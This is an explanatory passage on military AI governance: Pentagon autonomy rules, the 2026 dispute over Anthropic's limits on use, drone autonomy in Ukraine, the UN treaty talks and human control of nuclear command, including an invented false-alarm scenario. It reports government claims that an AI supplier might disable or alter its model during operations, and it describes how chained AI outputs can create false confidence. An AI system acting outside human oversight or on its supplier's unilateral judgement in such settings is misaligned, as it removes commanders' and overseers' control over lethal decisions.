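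Campaigners want a stricter standard, *meaningful human control*, under which people must understand, direct and be able to stop an attack. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV, says the directive's wording falls far short of that standard. The gap is hard to measure because states do not agree on what meaningful control would involve.

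The 2023 edition adds some substance to the general rule. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. A new autonomous weapon also has to pass two reviews by senior officials, unless it belongs to an exempt category:

1. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering review the project with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design allows for human judgement, that there are plans to test it, and that lawyers have made a preliminary assessment.
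2. Before the military fields the weapon, the under secretary for acquisition takes the research official's place on the panel. The panel checks that the weapon has worked under realistic conditions against an adversary's countermeasures, that operators can understand and control it, and that it has passed a final legal review.

The exemptions cover most of the weapons that armed forces use today. Semi-autonomous weapons and supervised defences for crewed ships and bases, such as Phalanx, need no senior review. The 2023 edition also exempted supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels against attacking equipment. The directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons or unguided munitions. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review but not the legal review.

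The directive therefore sets a procedure for approving autonomous weapons rather than banning them. An army that wanted a drone to hunt for soldiers without supervision could apply for permission, and three officials could grant it. The directive is also a departmental policy, so a defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Its main value is that it makes named officials answer for the decision and requires tests before a weapon is deployed.

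### Doctrine, memorandum and command in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on joint targeting, which sets out how the armed forces decide what to attack. It did not announce the change or publish the document, which is unclassified, but Bloomberg obtained a copy and reported on it in June. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", with people initiating actions. It forecasts a move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

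A machine that initiated attacks in this way would hold authority over lethal force. But the chapter describes a possible future and does not authorise any particular weapon. A weapon of this kind would still have to go through the directive's reviews. The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It also calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

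A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That may describe current practice with AI, but the directive requires less. The statement also does not specify which decisions count as critical.

In June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the defence secretary, now titled Secretary of War, 90 days to update the directive and told him to review it every year. The update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It must also fit the memorandum's general policy of adopting AI faster while keeping it reliable, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective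 action as needed. An autonomous weapon would meet that definition if a person watched it and could stop it, and might meet it even if the person corrected it only after its first mistake.

The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment". It holds commanders responsible and describes the chain of command as a succession of individuals, which implies that people give the orders. But it does not specify how much of an attack they must decide. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden administration's policies, told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change". He thought it sensible to adapt the directive as the technology changed, and said the Pentagon had announced the update before the memorandum ordered it.

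The deadline passed in early September. That week, the Washington Examiner commentary *Trump’s AI mandate* urged the Pentagon to build human control into the weapons themselves instead of relying on a better definition. By early December, the 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public edition. The Pentagon may have finished the revision without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The law requires it to notify the defence committees in Congress, but not the public, of any change to the directive, and the memorandum provides for a classified annex.

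On 30 September Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants the command to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027 and plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. A new unified command needs authorisation from Congress, but the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth can delegate existing powers to it if Congress does not pass legislation.

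The command's stated mission, to build and sustain large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems, is narrower than its name suggests. Many of these systems may be remotely piloted, with a person making every decision to attack. But buying so many drones could create pressure for autonomy, because each one that cannot fly and fight by itself would need a pilot.

### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's objection

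Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, supplied AI to the Pentagon's classified networks on the condition that the military not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that its AI suppliers permit all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused to drop either limit.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his reasons for the limit in a public statement on 26 February. He defended the partly autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine and accepted that fully autonomous ones might one day be essential to national defence. But he argued that the most advanced AI was not yet reliable enough for them, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving its reliability. His statement bases the limit mainly on the reliability of current AI, so the limit could change as systems improve. Bloomberg reported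 that the company also wanted humans to make the final decision to use force.

The Pentagon replied that it did not want to build weapons that operate without human involvement, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. It objected to letting a supplier decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. This objection is serious because voters can remove a government but not a company's management, and a commander who depends on a tool needs to know that nobody will withdraw it during a battle.

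The government then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. Anthropic sued in March. Government lawyers argued that the company might disable or alter its model during an operation if it thought the military had broken one of its limits on use. Anthropic answered that it could not switch off a model already running on the military's closed networks.

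The first court rulings differed. In late March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation, made under another law, while it considered the case. Neither court ruled on whether Claude was fit for autonomous weapons.

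The June memorandum favored the Pentagon's position on control. It orders the security agencies to ensure that no company can disable or substantially change an AI system the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It also tells them to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, although agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* described the feud as ongoing. Bloomberg reported the same month that Anthropic's tools had supported American operations in Iran.

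Both sides claimed to oppose weapons that act without human involvement, and much of the quarrel was therefore about who sets the limit and what the words mean. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the Pentagon should update its definitions instead of replacing them. Under the directive, a supervised gun such as Phalanx is an autonomous weapon, whereas Amodei wrote of "fully" autonomous weapons, which leave people out of the loop entirely. A contract that banned all autonomous weapons as the directive defines them would rule out defences the Navy has used for decades, but a ban on only the "fully" autonomous ones might permit a drone that chooses whom to attack while an operator watches.

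### What machines have done in recent wars

Public evidence about autonomy in combat is poor. A video of a strike does not show whether a pilot or a program chose the target, and manufacturers have reasons to exaggerate how autonomous their weapons are. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information often does not establish how much people were involved in a particular attack. The better-documented cases differ greatly in what the machine did.

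| Case | What the machine did | What people did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian attack drones with terminal guidance | Followed the target and steered into it | Found and selected the target | Strong, from wide use |
| Ukrainian raid on Russian bomber bases, 2025 | Continued along a planned route if the radio link failed | Chose the targets and flew the drones | Ukraine's own account |
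| Saker Scout drone, Ukraine, 2023 | Found, identified and attacked vehicles | Launched it | The maker's claim |
| V2U drone, Russia, 2025 | Searched for and selected targets | Launched it | Ukrainian study of wreckage |
| Kargu-2 drone, Libya, 2020 | Could attack without a data link | Unknown | A UN panel, with no confirmed autonomous kill |
| Lavender software, Gaza, from 2023 | Marked people as suspected militants | Approved the strikes | Anonymous officers, disputed by the army |

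Terminal guidance is the most common of these. A pilot flies a small drone by video, finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen. Radio jamming usually cuts the link in the last few hundred metres, because jammers sit near the things they protect and the drone loses its line of sight as it descends. Onboard software then tracks the marked object from frame to frame and steers towards it. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that such software could raise the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent.

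A drone that keeps tracking a marked vehicle after losing its link to the pilot would be semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive, like a homing missile. Its typical error is to lose the vehicle behind smoke or trees and follow a similar object nearby, which the pilot cannot correct without the link.

Jamming also gives armies a reason to build drones that can choose their own targets, because a drone that loses its link before the pilot has found a target is otherwise useless. Saker's makers told *New Scientist* in 2023 that their drone had chosen its own targets on a small scale, and Ukrainian military intelligence concluded from captured parts that Russia's V2U was designed to do the same. Neither claim is backed by an independently confirmed attack. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports activists' view that drones able to strike independently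 have appeared in a few places but are not yet widely used.

Both armies in Ukraine also counter jamming with drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable for many kilometres. Jamming doesn't affect the cable, so the pilot sees the target until impact. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, but its success weakens the claim that electronic warfare makes autonomous weapons unavoidable.

Lavender raised a different problem because it controlled no weapon. According to the Israeli magazine *+972*, which interviewed six intelligence officers in 2024, the program marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied that it uses AI to identify terrorists and described the software as a database that helps analysts combine information. If the officers were right, people formally made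 every decision but exercised little judgement. Neither the Pentagon's directive nor most treaty proposals cover such decision-support software.

An American strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, raised similar questions in 2026. The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. The attack killed an estimated 120 children, according to NDTV, and the Pentagon announced an investigation. Press reports in March said a preliminary inquiry pointed to outdated information about the site.

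Public evidence does not establish whether AI played any part in choosing the school. American forces used AI tools, including Anthropic's, in the Iran campaign, but not necessarily for this target. The explanation that the information was outdated does not rule out AI involvement, since software could have passed on the old record without flagging it. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation might prevent certain targeting errors, for instance by checking proposed targets against public maps and alerting an analyst to discrepancies. Such a program would have no authority over force, and its false alarms would only take up an analyst's time.

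### From expert meetings to an agreed text

The main treaty talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons through separate protocols. It has 128 parties. Its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the usual example of a ban that states agreed on before anyone had used the weapon in war.

The parties held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties, which has met every year since. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven nonbinding guiding principles. The most important are that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and that states should review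 new weapons for legality. Almost any state could accept the principles because they mostly restate duties that armed forces already had.

The group's instructions became more concrete over time, as the official wording shows.

| Year | What the parties told the group to do |
|---|---|
| 2021 | "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
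| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The first wording comes from the sixth review conference (United Nations, 2022), and the second from the mandate quoted in a United Nations (2025) report. An "instrument" can be a treaty or a political declaration, and the phrase "without prejudging its nature" in the 2023 mandate left both options open.

Under this mandate, the group worked on a single draft for three years. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), included the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has". The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who spoke at a preparatory meeting recorded by the United Nations.

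According to a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the report treats a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. It excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the time. That would probably exclude a drone with terminal guidance, because its pilot chooses both. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair called this a "working characterization" during the final session, so it is not yet a legal definition.

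The text also lists measures to help armed forces obey the law:

- They should use these weapons under a responsible human chain of command.
- They should limit the scale of the operation, the types of target, the duration and the area.
- They should be able to deactivate or neutralise the weapon where feasible.
- They should guard against bias in data and AI models, and against automation bias in the people who use them.

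These limits are useful because a weapon that may attack only radar stations in a small area for an hour leaves much less to chance than one that roams a province for a week. But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) pointed out in a paper for the conference that the experts had not agreed on any specific prohibition. A ban on weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict had broad support but did not make it into the final text, and neither did a ban on weapons that target people.

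### Why governments disagree

Before the 2026 review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. In a joint paper, they asked for a mandate to negotiate a new protocol by a fixed date. They argued, among other things, that after more than a decade of discussion, states should negotiate their remaining differences rather than repeat the debate. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told reporters that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, also called for a binding instrument.

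Supporters of a treaty have practical as well as moral reasons. The UN human rights office warned that without a ban, autonomous weapons that target people could spread to armed groups and criminal organisations. A binding rule would also be harder to drop than a national policy, which a new government can rewrite in 90 days.

In a paper of 4 November, the United States said it preferred a non-binding document, which governments could apply without waiting for ratification and revise as technology and military practice changed. It also argued that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The argument for flexibility has some merit, because a treaty that defined autonomy by the technology of 2026 might soon be out of date. But the ICRC's proposals define the banned weapons by their effects and targets, and those definitions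 would stay current much longer.

Russia has long maintained that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that it makes little sense to regulate weapons without an agreed definition. Israel has also opposed new binding rules, arguing that existing law applies and that autonomy may make attacks more accurate. According to CNA, advocacy groups believe that Russia, like the United States and other leading developers, wants fewer limits on building autonomous weapons. Both explanations may be true, since a state can believe that the law is adequate and also benefit from leaving it unchanged.

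China and Japan take positions in between. China has supported a ban in principle, but in 2022 it proposed reserving the term "unacceptable" for weapons that are lethal, act without any human involvement, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways people do not expect. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all these features, so such a ban would prohibit very little. Japan told the United Nations in 2024 that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons that act without any human involvement, but that it wanted "effective rules" rather than legally binding ones. 日本時事新聞 defends that position by arguing that a protocol without China, Russia and North Korea would restrict Japan but not them.

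The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority, and in its votes few states have openly opposed further UN work on autonomous weapons. Its disarmament committee has voted on the subject every year since 2023.

| Committee vote | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

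The vote totals barely changed, but the resolutions became more demanding. The first mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, while the latest called on the parties to the CCW to move to negotiations. The United States voted for the first and against the latest. In 2026 Belarus, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against, and China abstained.

These votes overstate support for a treaty, because such General Assembly resolutions are not binding and a government can vote for talks without accepting any particular result. At the midpoint of the review conference, the campaign's own count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* was well below 163, although not every UN member belongs to the CCW. The supporters were still a large group and far outnumbered the opposition.

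### The review conference of November 2026

The seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes a similar tactic two years earlier, when Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the meeting restricted observers. The 2026 conference never adopted its agenda or rules of procedure. Procedural disputes also prevented it from reviewing how states were carrying out the convention, the ordinary task of a review conference.

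Delegates had three main proposals to consider. The third, intended as a compromise, came from Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee. His draft gave the seven countries the negotiations they wanted but allowed an extra year (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

| Proposal | Result | Deadline | Meeting days |
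|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven countries | Draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | Draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Early on Saturday 21 November, the conference agreed on the last of these. The parties told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", again without prejudging its nature. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said only that some delegations had objected to the word. The final document does not record who objected or why.

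The choice of verb mattered because "negotiate" would have suggested that states had accepted the aim of a treaty. With "elaborate", one government could regard the work as drafting a treaty and another could regard it as drafting guidelines. The compromise adopted Schialer's deadline and the number of meeting days the United States had proposed, but left open whether the work should lead to a treaty.

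The mandate still went further than the previous one. The group must now write a complete instrument, not only a list of elements, and the conference formally endorsed the September text as the basis. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and, according to Anews, told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was "still open". She also acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

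### What remains undecided until 2028

The expert group will meet for ten days in each of the next two years, beginning on 1 March 2027, and will report to the parties in 2028. It must examine how existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons, which measures would help states comply, and whether the law needs to be codified or developed. It must then recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

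The parties have therefore postponed deciding whether there will be a treaty. Its content is also undecided, and the group could recommend the bans that the ICRC wants, general duties like those in the September text, or some mixture. Thöni expects the talks to clarify which weapons the law could prohibit and which it could only regulate, but the mandate does not require anyone to agree on any prohibition.

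The group adopts its report by consensus, so one government can block a recommendation for a protocol. If the report includes one, the parties must also accept it by consensus. The protocol would then bind only the states that ratified it. The blinding laser protocol, which is far less controversial, had 111 parties in May 2026, more than thirty years after its adoption.

The consensus rule has a reasonable purpose. A treaty on autonomous weapons would achieve more if the countries that build them joined it, and they are more likely to join if nobody can outvote them. The rule also encourages the most reluctant governments to take part in the talks. But it gives those governments little reason to compromise, since a failure to agree leaves them free to do as they like.

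Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, without the countries that oppose it. Governments did this for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after the CCW had failed to ban either. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out the countries with the largest armed forces, but its supporters have until the 2028 deadline to decide whether to keep waiting for them.

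## Human control of nuclear weapons and the use of AI in nuclear command

Governments have failed to agree on a treaty about autonomous weapons, but they have found it much easier to promise human control of nuclear weapons. All five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) have done so, and India and Pakistan have made similar promises. But the promises cover different parts of the process from warning to launch, and under some of them software could supply everything a leader knows about an attack.

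### What the nuclear powers have promised

In 2021 a US commission on AI and national security recommended that the major powers affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, a former American official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, suggested a similar pledge at the White House that year. He recalled that defence officials found the idea weird and wondered why anyone would let AI make that decision.

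Formal pledges began in 2022. The Arms Control Association has collected their wording.

| Date | Who made the pledge | Key words | What people must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | Not specified |
| August 2022 | United States, Britain and France | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Preparing a decision and carrying it out |
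| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| 2024 | US Congress, in the defence act for 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Carrying out the decision |
| November 2025 | China | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | The weapons |
| February 2026 | India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions |
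| May 2026 | United States | "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Preparing a decision and carrying it out |
| May 2026 | Russia | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | Not specified |

The United States and Russia made their 2026 pledges in national reports to that year's NPT review conference. France's report referred to the 2022 pledge. Pakistan has supported "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons and urged every nuclear power to endorse it. The association lists no pledge by Israel or North Korea.

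The Biden-Xi statement would let software alone assess a missile warning and send the leader a recommendation, because it requires human control only over the decision itself. The 2022 pledge by the three Western powers probably would not, because it also covers actions "informing" the decision, so a person would have to assess the warning before it reached the leader. But the pledge covers only "critical" actions and does not list them. A government could claim that judging a warning is critical but sorting satellite images is not, even though a misread image can produce the warning.

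According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, a human in the loop has historically meant that people check what nuclear command systems report, deal with technical faults and make the launch decision. Petrov was in the loop in that sense, although he had no authority to launch. A government could replace every officer in his position with software and still comply with the Biden-Xi statement.

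The American wording has also become looser. In its nuclear policy review of October 2022, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. In the 2026 report, the promise covers informing and executing those decisions "in all cases" but no longer mentions all critical actions. The Arms Control Association treats this as a reaffirmation, which may be how the government meant it. But a single person somewhere in the warning process would satisfy the literal wording of the new version.

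In the 2025 defence act, Congress required human action to carry out an order to use nuclear weapons. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, quotes a passage in which the act also declares that AI should not compromise the working of the weapons or the checks that an order is genuine. The passage does not mention the assessment of warnings.

Russia's promise of a "decisive role" for human judgement is vague, and Russia has opposed putting more specific phrases into international agreements. In a comment to the United Nations, it rejected "meaningful human control", among other terms, because international law does not define it. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to Russia's own wording.

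Pranay Vaddi, who was the White House's senior director for arms control, told ChinaTalk that he would not call the Biden-Xi statement an agreement. The same sentence appeared in both governments' accounts of one meeting. Vaddi still considered the statement a success after about two years of American effort. A broader attempt failed. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, points out that the first draft of an American-led declaration on military AI repeated the 2022 pledge, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. He also notes that the 2022 pledge does not mention AI.

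### After the first nuclear weapon

The pledges are least clear about what happens once a nuclear war has begun. In its 2022 review, the United States promised human involvement in decisions to "initiate and terminate" the use of nuclear weapons, which leaves it unclear whether humans would be involved in the decisions in between. McGuire insisted that a person must make the first decision to use them, but expected governments to delegate many later decisions, possibly to AI.

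In Vaddi's example, a president approves a plan to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, and autonomous weapons already in the region then find and strike the individual launchers without further approval. He stressed that no American nuclear delivery system has such autonomy now.

Christopher Ford, a former senior arms-control official at the State Department, goes further in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026). He sees some logic in letting AI choose targets and fire for *damage limitation*, the attempt to destroy as many of an enemy's remaining nuclear weapons as possible after all-out war has started. Speed matters most at that point, much as it does when a ship's crew switches its gun to automatic because several missiles are approaching. He accepts that this would break with the Biden-Xi statement.

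The comparison with a ship's gun is weak, because the gun fires at missiles over open sea, while nuclear strikes on launchers would kill people living nearby. The system would also have to correctly detect the start of an all-out war, which brings back the problem of false warnings. The Pentagon may rely less on such plans in future anyway. *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (Arms Control Association, 2026) cites an August 2026 NBC News report that the official leading the Pentagon's nuclear strategy review wanted to put less emphasis on damage limitation without abandoning it.

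### The vote at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until the world has eliminated nuclear weapons. It urged nuclear powers to publish policies explaining how they would put this into practice and confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

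The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan did not vote against it. Four of the five recognised nuclear powers opposed a text whose central principle they claim to share. The text also took note of the earlier British and French pledge.

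*U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American government explained its opposition to a related resolution on military AI in general by citing a risk of "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology. The same objection may also explain its vote on nuclear command. The nuclear resolution covers whole command systems as well as the launch decision, and it describes human control as a temporary measure until disarmament. A government could object to either point even if it does not want a machine to launch its missiles.

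The number of abstentions suggests that the resolution had weaker support than the Assembly's work on autonomous weapons, on which only eight countries abstained in committee that autumn. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* attributes the resolution's limits partly to a divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

The resolution also put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. That October, India told the disarmament committee that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*.

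### Where AI could enter nuclear command

Nuclear command has used automation from the start. The radars at Thule relied on automatic signal processing to filter out clutter, and by the 1970s American satellites used software to pick out the infrared signature of a missile. In *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, Rautenbach (2022) argues that newer machine learning could reduce human error and bias in a crisis, but could raise the chance of nuclear use in ways that are hard to notice.

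| Part of the process | What AI could do | What the public record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor analysis | Distinguish missiles from debris or reflected sunlight | Decades of ordinary automation, and American experiments with AI |
| Warning assessment | Combine sensor reports and estimate whether an attack is under way | Proposals |
| Intelligence fusion | Search, combine and summarise reports from many sources | Use in conventional targeting, and unspecified data analysis at STRATCOM |
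| Attack options | Suggest targets and weapons and estimate civilian deaths | Proposals |
| Communications | Detect jamming or intrusion and reroute messages | Research on automatic network defence |

In March 2026, Richard Correll, the head of STRATCOM, told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help analyse "vast data streams" (quoted in Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). This is the clearest official statement of actual use, but it confirms only that STRATCOM uses AI, not that AI assesses missile warnings or recommends nuclear attacks.

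*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball 2026) describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to integrate AI into nuclear command. Daryl Kimball, the Arms Control Association's executive director, may be right, but the public evidence for this is thin, especially for China and Russia. Two earlier assessments also suggest caution. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear power intended to put AI directly into its command systems or formal decision procedures. In January 2026 Hays wrote that the United States had not made an explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points.

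American plans point towards closer integration of AI with nuclear command. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that the Pentagon's strategy for linking the command networks of all its services includes nuclear command as one of five lines of effort. AI is central to the part of that strategy concerned with interpreting incoming data. McGuire rejects keeping AI out altogether. He expects it to be hugely useful throughout nuclear command, especially for early warning, as long as the president alone decides on nuclear use.

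### How software could shape a decision: an invented false alarm

Suppose two nuclear powers are in a serious crisis, and a fire breaks out at a fuel depot beside a missile base in one of them. Three tanks explode within a minute. The other country uses AI at every stage before the decision.

1. *Sensor analysis.* Software trained on test launches labels the three flashes as missiles. It discards as noise the images in which the flames stay on the ground.
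2. *Warning assessment.* The radar that should confirm the launches is down for repairs. A second program, adjusted for the crisis, treats the outage as possible sabotage and rates the attack warning "high confidence". The duty officer has 90 seconds to object and cannot see the discarded images, so she approves the rating.
3. *Intelligence fusion.* A language model searches for information relevant to an attack. It puts troop movements and the enemy leader's departure from the capital at the top of its summary. A local news report about the fire appears near the end, and nobody reads that far.
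4. *Attack options.* A planning program ranks the possible responses by how many enemy missiles each would destroy. Waiting would destroy none, so it comes last.
5. *Communications.* The network is overloaded, and software gives priority to messages about a launch. A call from a satellite engineer who has noticed something odd about the flames stays in the queue.

The national leader then picks the first option on the list. A person has made the decision, as the Biden-Xi statement requires. Since an officer also approved the warning, the government could even claim to have kept the 2022 Western pledge.

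This error could be large. In the earlier illustrative example, a single alarm in a crisis had odds of 1 to 2, or a one in three chance, of being real. Suppose the leader treats the warning rating and the intelligence summary as two independent confirmations, each 20 times more likely in a real attack than in a false alarm. The odds then appear to be 200 to 1, or 99.5 per cent, which is above that example's 99 per cent threshold for firing. But both outputs depend on the first program's mistake. If they add no evidence, the chance of an attack is still one in three.

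Shanahan warns that AI in nuclear command and related systems "may create false confidence in the information" that shapes leaders' decisions. An error in one program can spread to others that use its output, and leaders under stress may trust the result because of automation bias. He also worries about systems outside nuclear command. If an intelligence analyst uses a language model for an assessment that later reaches the president, the president and everyone else in the room may be unaware that AI was used.

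He bases his warning on how complex software behaves rather than on a known nuclear incident, and he accepts that some of these effects may differ little from those of older technology. People made most of the mistakes in the invented example long before they had AI, including treating a broken sensor as a sign of attack. But a chain of programs could turn one error into several matching reports within seconds.

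The same technology could also have exposed the mistake. A program could have compared the flashes with a map of fuel depots, detected that the flames did not rise, and moved the news report to the top of the summary. Its designers would have needed to make it search for innocent explanations as thoroughly as for signs of attack, and ensure that its findings reached someone with time to consider them.

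### What carries over from autonomous weapons

Nuclear officers need the same things the Patriot crews needed in 2003, including a source of information that the computer does not control and practice at holding fire, but their workload is different. Ford cites a press report that an operator could approve as many as 80 targets an hour with the Maven targeting software, compared with 30 without it. That operator may become careless through repetition. A president would face the decision once, probably without rehearsal, and the greater danger is that all the advisers have read the same computer-generated assessment.

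Responsibility is easier to assign at the top of the nuclear chain of command, because everyone knows who gave the order. Lower down, investigators might be unable to establish whether to blame a false warning on the training data, the program or the officer who accepted it. Courts and the other institutions that hold people to account also might not survive the war. Clear responsibility is therefore useful mainly beforehand, because it gives officials a reason to test their systems properly.

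Warship defense and nuclear command both leave little time to decide, but acting fast achieves less in the nuclear case. An automatic gun on a warship can shoot down an incoming missile, while a nuclear counterattack can only punish the attacker or destroy weapons still on the ground. The best practical argument for letting a ship's gun fire by itself therefore mostly does not apply to nuclear weapons.

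Testing is also much harder than for an air-defence system, which armies can try against thousands of drones and aircraft, counting its mistakes. To be 95 per cent confident that a program would wrongly recommend a launch in fewer than one in 10,000 serious false alarms, a government would need to test it on about 30,000 independent alarms without a single such error. The United States held four threat assessment conferences in the eighteen months from January 1979. At that rate, 30,000 alarms would take more than 11,000 years. Engineers could simulate that many in a day, but the results would depend on whether they had imagined the right kinds of alarm.

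Average performance is also a less useful measure for nuclear launch systems than for other autonomous weapons. One argument for autonomous weapons is that they might wrongly kill fewer people than soldiers do, even if they sometimes make terrible mistakes. But a nuclear launch system's first serious mistake could kill millions of people and start a war that kills many more. Even a system that performed better than human officers on average would be unacceptable if it had a small chance of failing this way and people could avoid that risk by waiting.

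Guaranteed retaliation may deter an attack or, as defenders of Perimeter claim, let leaders wait before launching. This argument for automation has no close equivalent for drones. But deterrence also depends on how rival leaders read each other's fears, values and politics, and Ford doubts that AI can manage this well. Shanahan adds that merely believing that a rival has reduced human control could be destabilising.

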